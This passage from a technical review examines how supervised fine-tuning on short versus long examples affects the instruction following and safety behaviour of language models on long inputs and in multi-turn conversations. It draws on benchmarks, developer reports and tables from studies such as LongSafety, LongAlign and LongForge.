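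Refusals rose in one model and fell in another, so long input doesn't always make models refuse less. The drop in performance on harmful tasks may not mean the models are safer, because an agent that accepts a harmful task and then loses track of its steps causes less harm only because it is less competent. More refusals are an improvement only if the model doesn't also refuse more harmless requests. A safety test at these lengths should therefore count refused harmful tasks, completed harmful tasks and refused harmless tasks separately.

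*LIFBench* (2024), an early benchmark for instruction following in long contexts, tested 20 models on 11 tasks in three scenarios, with adjustable input lengths. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) measured how instruction following changes as the number of instructions grows, using four formats and placing the instructions either in the system prompt or elsewhere. It varied context length only when measuring hallucination, so it doesn't show how well models follow a fixed set of instructions as the input gets longer.

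Longer system prompts usually contain more rules, so the effect of length is easy to confuse with the effect of the number of rules. If a model obeys each rule 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, it obeys all of them about 90 percent of the time with 10 rules but only about 37 percent of the time with 100. A test of length should therefore keep the rules constant.

Long sessions also give an agent more chances to break a rule. Suppose it obeys the schema rule on 99.9 percent of calls, whatever the input length. The median coding session in the TraceLab logs has about 16 model calls, and the agent would complete a session of that length without a violation 98 percent of the time. For a session of 1,100 calls, the figure would be only 33 percent. Long sessions would contain far more violations even though the agent was just as likely to obey the rule on each call. A real decline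 would show up only in the violation rate per call, measured at each input length.

### Many turns without many tokens

A conversation can be hard for a model even when it is short. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compares performance on the same tasks when a single message contains the full instruction and when a simulated user reveals the details over several turns. Across 15 models and six kinds of generation task, performance was an average of 39 percent lower with multiple turns, according to the abstract, though a figure in the paper gives 35 percent.

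In the study, aptitude is performance in the best of the simulated conversations, and unreliability is the gap between the best and the worst. Aptitude fell somewhat, while unreliability grew a great deal. The models often guessed missing details, tried to give a full solution too early and then relied on it too heavily. For example, a user might ask for a function that sorts customer records and mention two turns later that some records have no date. A model that has already written the function may patch it badly instead of starting again.

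Because the information is the same in both conditions, the drop comes mainly from how it is presented. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the main problem is that models misread what users want, not that they lack ability. When a separate component rewrote the user's messages to make the intention clear, the models recovered much of their performance. The paper also points out that the simulated users never corrected a wrong assumption, as many real users would. The original results may therefore overstate how often people meet this problem, but they show that good single-turn behaviour doesn't guarantee good behaviour over several turns.

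Training on multi-turn conversations can close most of the gap between multi-turn and single-turn performance. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used a model as its own teacher. One copy saw the whole task in a single message, and a second copy, which saw the same information spread over several turns, was trained to match the first copy's behaviour. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-turn performance and largely kept their single-turn abilities. The models already had the skill but needed practice using it over several turns.

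If the Apertus data is typical, many models get little practice with multi-turn conversations in SFT. Only about 30,000 of its 3.7 million text examples have three or more turns, and Xu and colleagues describe the mixture as thin on long multi-turn conversations. The dedicated safety set is smaller still, with 13,765 examples, or 0.4 percent of the total. Adding filler text to one-turn examples would make them longer, but would not teach the model to revise an early assumption or to keep refusing after a user has asked five times.

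### OpenAI's reports on long conversations

OpenAI described a similar weakness in ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). The company wrote that its safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that violates the safeguards.

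A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so the training remains in place but must have less influence on the replies as the conversation grows. The statement gives no lengths or failure rates. Several things also change together in a long conversation: the input gets longer, the user has more opportunities to repeat a request, and the model's own earlier replies become part of the text it continues.

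Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that its latest models were over 95 percent reliable in longer conversations. The test used long conversations based on real-world situations and chosen because they were likely to produce failures. In a separate test on suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour in 91 percent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. The tests differ, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the model is safer in long conversations than in short ones. The report doesn't give the length of the long conversations in messages or tokens.

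In May 2026, OpenAI addressed cases in which an earlier message changes the meaning of a later one. A question about medicine doses may be ordinary by itself but alarming after signs of suicidal intent, so a safe answer depends on using distant text. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that new training and policies improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50 percent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent.

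Training also improved instruction following on long agent runs. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts", meaning long autonomous runs, and that a model trained specifically to remember instructions stayed aligned for longer. This supports the idea that the behaviour needs its own training, but OpenAI gives neither scores nor the length of the training runs, and all four reports rely on the company's own evaluations.

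### Safety training with and without long text

If a model behaves worse on longer inputs, that doesn't show that short training examples caused the decline. It might behave worse on long inputs however long its safety examples were, just as base models retrieve less accurately from longer inputs. Training the same model on safety examples of different lengths would test this directly, but few studies do this.

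Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared long and short safety training data in *LongSafety*, a project separate from the benchmark of the same name. They assembled about 17,000 examples averaging 40.9K tokens, each with a long text, a question and a safe reply. They then made a short version by removing the long text from each example. Each version made up half of its own training mixture, and the other half was LongAlign, the general long-context dataset mentioned earlier. Training lasted 1,000 updates of eight examples each.

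The test has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions, cut to 32K tokens where necessary. Each has four options: a safe and relevant answer, one that misunderstands the task, one that fails to find the information, and one that is unsafe despite recognising the risk. The table gives the percentage of safe choices and scores on SALAD-Bench, a set of short harmful requests. HH-RLHF and BeaverTails are widely used collections of short safety data.

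| Safety data mixed with LongAlign | Llama-3.1-8B, long test | Qwen2.5-7B, long test | Llama-3.1-8B, SALAD-Bench | Qwen2.5-7B, SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2 | 51.4 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 52.3 | 12.3 | 10.7 |
| BeaverTails | 46.4 | 50.8 | 2.9 | 7.8 |
| LongSafety, short version | 50.4 | 59.1 | 13.8 | 14.7 |
| LongSafety, long version | 54.5 | 63.7 | 33.7 | 35.7 |

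In both models, the short version produced more than 60 percent of the long version's gain on the long test, so safety behaviour learned from short questions carried over in part, at least when the mixture also included general long examples. The long text added another 4.1 points for Llama and 4.6 for Qwen. The choice of questions mattered about as much or more, since the short version beat the two standard safety sets by 4 to 8 points. Five of the test's ten task types also appear in LongSafety, which gives both versions an advantage over the standard sets.

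Huang and colleagues conclude that short safety data and general long-context training are not enough together. Their results suggest this but don't isolate the effect of length. In some training examples, the long text contains the harmful material that the reply responds to, so removing it shortens the example and also removes the model's practice in recognizing harm within a document. The SALAD-Bench scores suggest that this matters. The long version's advantage on that benchmark's short requests was about 20 points, far larger than on the long test, so the long examples must have taught something useful at any length.

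The difference on the long test is also small enough that other choices could have as large an effect. The group also trained on the long version, apparently without LongAlign. Llama then scored 50.6, almost the same as with the short version plus LongAlign, while Qwen rose to 66.5. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a test of 1,000 questions can reliably detect a difference of about 4 points if two models disagree on a fifth of the questions. This estimate ignores variation between training runs.

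When the input limit was raised to 128K tokens, Qwen kept most of the benefit of LongSafety training, scoring 64.6 with it and 49.6 without it. But the questions average 41.9K tokens, so at most a third of them can be 128K tokens long. The questions are also multiple choice, and a model that picks the safe answer from a list might not write it unprompted.

A cleaner experiment would keep the harmful passage and reply in each training example fixed and vary only the amount of unrelated text around them, perhaps from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens. One group of models would train on LongAlign alone, to show how much general long-context training contributes. All the models would then write answers to harmful and harmless requests at several input lengths. If short training examples cause the decline, safe behaviour should drop more between 8K and 128K tokens in models trained on short examples than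 in those trained on long ones, while both groups refuse harmless requests equally often.

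## How much long training data is needed, and of what kind

Few experiments vary the length of training examples while holding everything else fixed, so developers have chosen how much long data to use mostly from practical experience and partly by copying each other's recipes. Most train on short conversations and add long ones in a later stage or as a small part of the mixture.

### What developers do

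Qwen2.5-Turbo (2024) was tuned in two stages, a pattern later models followed. Qwen Team first made two passes over the data used for the other Qwen2.5 models, which has more than a million examples of up to 32,768 tokens. The second stage mixed these short examples with long ones of up to 262,144 tokens. The team says the second stage improved instruction following on long tasks and preserved performance on short ones, but it doesn't report the amount of long data or the scores from before that stage.

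NVIDIA used 256K sequences throughout Nemotron 3 Nano's SFT, but reached that length in steps for a version that also handles images, video and sound. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), this version's SFT has seven stages, the last of which raises the sequence length from 49,152 to 262,144 tokens. The last stage uses 34.0 billion tokens, about 7 percent of the SFT total and about the same number as the repair stage for the 8B Apertus model. Long visual material, mostly documents, makes up 91 percent of these tokens. Long text makes up only 506 million, in about 2,200 examples that average 230,000 tokens each.

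The finished Omni model scores 41.0 on AA-LCR, a set of 100 questions, each on real documents totalling about 100,000 tokens, while the text-only Nano scores 35.9. The long stage may have helped, but the two models also differ in all of Omni's other SFT stages and in their reinforcement learning.

The newest recipe, described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), has the longest sequences. SFT for the Super model packs examples into sequences of up to 524,288 tokens. A hundred of these sequences hold about 9,100 examples, so the average example has at most about 5,800 tokens.

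The SFT sections of these four reports don't include runs that compare different amounts or lengths of long data. The closest thing to a test comes from an earlier stage of Super's training. After extending the window to a million tokens, NVIDIA trained the model on 65.4 billion tokens of mostly software-engineering data in sequences of 256K, and its RULER score at a million tokens fell from 79.9 to 33.5. Training on another 9 billion tokens at the full million-token length raised the score to 81.0.

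Sequences of 256K tokens are far longer than ordinary conversations, but they were only a quarter of this model's window. The damage occurred even though 5 percent of the data came from the earlier long-context stage. The learning rate also doubled and the subject matter changed, so length may not be the only cause. The repair needed only 14 percent as many tokens as the training that did the damage, which is encouraging for anyone planning a dedicated stage. However, both stages were continued pretraining, so the figure may not carry over to SFT.

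### How developers make long examples

The usual method is to have a language model write questions about real documents. Bai, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *LongAlign*, collected books, papers, code and other texts from nine sources. For each text, they asked Claude 2.1 for five questions of one type: general, summary, reasoning or information extraction. They kept one question per text and had Claude answer it, which produced 10,000 examples of 8K to 64K tokens.

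*Flora* (2025) builds long examples from short instructions, which it joins by category into one context, and adds an instruction that applies to the collection. For example, the context might hold 200 short exercises, and the model might have to give the answer to only one of them. This method can reach any length without a long document or an annotator who has read one. However, unrelated exercises probably give the model practice in selecting the right passage but little in combining several. In the context-synthesis experiment by Zhu, Chen and colleagues, joining unrelated passages to short document questions added less than a point.

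For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA also generated tasks whose answers depend on many parts of the input. In some, the model traces nodes and edges through a graph. In others, it translates a long document chunk by chunk, which requires far more writing than answering a single question. NVIDIA found that artificial exercises in tracking a position, retrieving an item and changing it improved translation further.

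Agent trajectories are recordings of an agent at work, so nobody has to write questions for them. NVIDIA reports that trajectories from long search and coding tasks can improve performance on long inputs generally, but the SFT section of its report gives no scores for this.

The software-engineering stage described above offers indirect evidence. NVIDIA ran the same 33-billion-token SFT on versions of Super with and without that stage. The stage raised the success rate on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, from 6.4 to 10.4 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the success rate hardly changed with the OpenHands agent program but rose from 48.4 to 61.8 percent with Codex. Trajectories made up only 10 percent of the stage's data, while GitHub issues with their fixes made up 41 percent, so we can't attribute the gain to trajectories alone.

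### Where synthetic examples go wrong

A long document does not guarantee that the answer uses much of it. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongForge*, measured this for 1,000 examples from each of seven public datasets, including LongAlign. They had a language model find the passages that support each sentence of an answer and connect passages and sentences into a graph. A program then computed four quantities:

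- breadth, the number of separate passages the answer uses
- depth, the longest chain of reasoning steps from a passage to the conclusion
- correctness, the share of steps that follow from their inputs
- completeness, the share of the requested items that the answer supplies.

Suppose a tenant gives notice on 3 March and asks when the lease ends. One clause starts the notice period on the first of the next month, and an amendment sets the period at two months. The answer uses both passages, so it has a breadth of two. It also takes two steps, first deriving a start on 1 April and then an end on 31 May, so it has a depth of two. An answer that only copied the amendment would have a breadth and depth of one.

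In the seven datasets, the average answer drew on only 12.1 percent of its document's chunks. If $n$ is the number of chunks in a document and $m$ the number that supply evidence, the data fit

$$m \propto n^{0.15}$$

A document ten times as long thus supplies evidence from only about 1.4 times as many chunks, so lengthening the documents mostly adds text for the model to ignore. Practice at ignoring text is useful for a needle-in-a-haystack test but much less useful for summarizing a document or comparing contracts.

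The answers also lacked intermediate reasoning in 43.4 percent of the examples. Of all reasoning steps, 23.3 percent did not follow from the evidence, and 10.2 percent of the examples left out something the question asked for. Training on such answers trains a model to make unsupported claims about long documents. These rates depend on the model used to judge the answers. The stricter of two human auditors agreed with it on about 93 percent of steps, so the share of unsupported steps could be off by several percentage points.

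Synthetic data can also teach a test format better than a general ability. Nemotron 3.5 Super, which was trained on synthetic graph-tracing tasks, scored 89.7 on GraphWalks, the highest of seven models in NVIDIA's comparison. It scored 68.6 on AA-LCR, which uses questions about real documents, the lowest of the seven. NVIDIA did not test a version without the graph data, but the contrast suggests that this training transferred poorly to real documents.

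To produce better examples, Chen and colleagues asked a model to write five questions per document, each requiring several steps and drawing on different passages. They checked each answer with the same graph analysis. If an answer failed, they told the model which step lacked support or which item was missing and let it try again, up to three times. On the first attempt, 87.5 percent of answers passed, and 99.2 percent passed in the end. Checking took about 135 model calls per accepted answer, compared with fewer than two for writing the question and answer.

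### More examples or better ones

LongAlign is still the clearest test of how much long data is needed. It extended ChatGLM3-6B to a 64K window, then tuned it on ShareGPT conversations mixed with different numbers of long examples. GPT-4 graded the resulting models' answers from 1 to 10 on LongBench-Chat, which has 50 questions about inputs of 10K to 100K tokens, and on MT-Bench, which has short conversations.

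| Long examples | LongBench-Chat | Questions on one document | Questions on several documents | Summaries | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.73 | 58.7 | 41.1 | 38.4 | 5.34 |
| 5,000 | 5.97 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 5.51 |
| 10,000 | 6.21 | 64.0 | 44.4 | 44.2 | 5.50 |

The first 5,000 long examples produced 90 percent of the gain on LongBench-Chat, though the other long tasks kept improving with more. Judging by the batch size and number of updates, 10,000 long examples made up about 10 to 14 percent of the total.

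This contradicts the ProLong result but fits Gao and colleagues' suggestion that long examples can make up for too little context extension. ChatGLM3's context extension used 10 billion tokens, a quarter of ProLong's amount. Its short data was ShareGPT, which also did worst in Gao and colleagues' comparison. Bai and colleagues don't report a score from before SFT, so the table can't show whether the long examples prevented a loss or taught something new.

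LongForge compares the quality of datasets at a fixed number of examples. Chen and colleagues tuned two base models on 2,048 examples from each dataset, with three runs per dataset, and averaged scores over six long-context benchmarks. Two of the datasets are their own. LongForge-1 has one question per document, and LongForge-N puts all of a document's questions in one conversation.

| Dataset | Mean length (tokens) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B |
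|---|---|---|---|
| LongMIT | 78,100 | 44.3 | 51.8 |
| LongForge-N | 24,000 | 50.6 | 57.9 |
| LongReward | 23,600 | 43.5 | 52.9 |
| LongForge-1 | 18,800 | 48.9 | 56.9 |
| SEALONG | 18,500 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| LongAlign | 17,000 | 41.3 | 50.3 |
| LongAlpaca | 12,400 | 40.4 | 51.6 |
| LongMagpie | 6,100 | 45.9 | 54.7 |
| LongFaith | 2,700 | 36.5 | 49.5 |

The length of the training examples predicts the scores poorly. LongMagpie scores higher than LongMIT on both models, though its examples are a thirteenth as long. LongReward and LongForge-N have examples of almost the same length, but their scores differ by 5 to 7 points.

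Adding more examples of the same kind also did little. Quadrupling the number of LongForge-1 examples raised the Qwen model's average by only 0.1 points, while using about five questions per document instead of one raised it by 1.0. When Chen and colleagues chose examples from the same pool to match the lower breadth and depth of the older datasets, the average fell by 1.2 points.

The experiment has no model tuned only on short data, so it can't show that long examples are necessary. It also measures what a small SFT run adds to a base model, and preserving an ability through a very large SFT stage on short data may take more long data. LongForge-N's 2,048 examples contain about 49 million tokens, which would be about 5 percent of a billion-token SFT stage like ProLong's but only 0.03 percent of the main SFT stage for the 8B Apertus model.

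### Packing and the weight of a short answer

The effect of a long example also depends on how the training program averages the loss. Suppose a batch has $K$ packed sequences that hold $M$ examples in total. Example $i$ has $N_i$ trained tokens and a summed loss of $L_i$ over them. A common way of averaging first takes the mean within each packed sequence $P_k$ and then the mean over sequences:

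$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{packed}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{i \in P_k} L_i}{\sum_{i \in P_k} N_i}$$

An example's weight then depends on which others share its sequence. To remove this effect, Bai and colleagues multiply each $L_i$ by $K/(N_iM)$ before adding up the losses in each sequence and averaging over sequences. Every example then gets the same weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{equal}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{L_i}{N_i}$$

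A batch might contain two sequences. The first holds a 60,000-token contract with a 50-token answer, and three short conversations with 650-token answers. The second holds 16 conversations with 500-token answers.

| Example | Weight with plain packing | Weight with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| The contract | 1.25% | 5% |
| Each conversation packed with it | 16.25% | 5% |
| Each conversation in the other sequence | 3.1% | 5% |

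The contract question has a quarter of the weight it would get if all 20 examples counted equally, because it shares a sequence with longer answers. If the contract filled a sequence alone, plain packing would instead give its 50 answer tokens half of the total weight. Averaging over all 10,000 trained tokens in the batch would make the weights independent of packing, but the contract question would get only 0.5 percent.

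Bai and colleagues report that their correction improves long-context performance by up to 10 percent. The LongBench-Chat score rose from 5.76 to 6.21 for ChatGLM3 and from 5.89 to 6.10 for Llama-2-7B, but results on other long tasks were mixed. With one run per setting and only 50 questions, this is weak evidence for a general benefit. The correction is still worth considering when long examples have very short answers, because without it a team might add thousands of these examples and barely change the loss.

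### The cost to short tasks

Developers also worry that training on long data will make a model worse at ordinary requests. Two studies seem to disagree on this. *When Long Helps Short* (2025) found that SFT on long examples improved performance on short tasks. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (August 2026) found that long-context variants of models did worse in 20 of 23 comparisons.

The 2025 study varies the examples used in SFT, while the 2026 result concerns context extension, an earlier stage of training that can harm short tasks even if SFT does not.

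The long-context variants did worse in 20 of 23 comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance. If the variants were equally good and the comparisons independent, this would happen at least that often only about once in 4,000 cases. But comparisons that share a model or benchmark are not independent, and the count doesn't show how large the losses were.

LongAlign supports the more favourable view of long SFT. Adding 10,000 long examples left the MMLU knowledge score at 45.5 and slightly raised the MT-Bench score. Instella's small decline on short tasks is harder to attribute to one training stage, because the comparison covers both context extension and SFT.

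The size of the context window and the length of SFT examples are therefore separate decisions. If the product never receives more than 100,000 tokens, extending the base model's window to a million could worsen its performance on short tasks for no benefit. Leaving long examples out of SFT will not undo any harm the extension caused.

SFT should still include short examples. *When Long Helps Short* also found that long examples make a model rely more on the text in front of it, while short ones make it rely more on what it learned in pretraining. An assistant for contracts needs to rely on the text, but answering a question without a document depends on knowledge from pretraining. The study found that mixing long and short examples reduces this bias.

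### Choosing a remedy

The decision should start with a test, using the control model and the production lengths described earlier. Without this test, a team may train on billions of tokens to fix a problem that SFT did not cause.

If the tuned model performs about as well as its base model on the longest inputs it will receive, the best choice is to leave the training data unchanged. This can happen after modest SFT on short data, as it did with ProLong, which lost only a little recall at 128K. If failures begin with a few hundred words of attached text, the remedy is safety examples with documents, and if they begin at the third turn, the remedy is conversations with more turns, rather than longer examples in either case.

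A small share of long data suits a team that sees a moderate drop in performance on long inputs, or that is about to run SFT anyway. LongForge suggests starting with about 2,000 carefully checked examples, with several questions per document. The team can then compare runs with 0, 2,000 and 8,000 long examples. Llama 3 needed only 0.1 percent long data, but percentages transfer badly between projects because SFT stages vary widely in size. The long examples should be in the mixture from the start, so they can prevent the drop as well as repair it.

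A dedicated stage makes more sense if the model has already collapsed on long inputs and repeating all of SFT would be too expensive. Apertus and Nemotron 3.5 Super both recovered after training at the full length of the context window. This takes a lot of compute, since attention requires 16 times as much work per token in a 262,144-token document as in a 16,384-token one. NVIDIA also warns that very long SFT stages can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning, so the stage should end when scores on realistic tasks level off. Before running such a stage, a team can try QK-Restore, which needs no training but recovered little in the worst cases.

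Shortening production inputs is the only one of these changes open to a team that cannot train the model. It works best when most of the history no longer matters. In NVIDIA's web-research tests, the program running the agent drops earlier turns once the conversation passes a set length, and the model records its progress in a memory tool. How much shortening helps depends on the input length at which performance starts to fall. Keeping inputs to 32K tokens would have avoided the collapse of the unrepaired 70B Apertus model, but the 8B model was already much weaker at that length and would have needed shorter inputs.

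Shortening can also remove necessary information. For example, a summary of the coding session from the first section might leave out the rule against changing the database schema. The program can prevent this by copying such rules word for word into every request, just before the newest message, which adds perhaps 20 tokens per rule.
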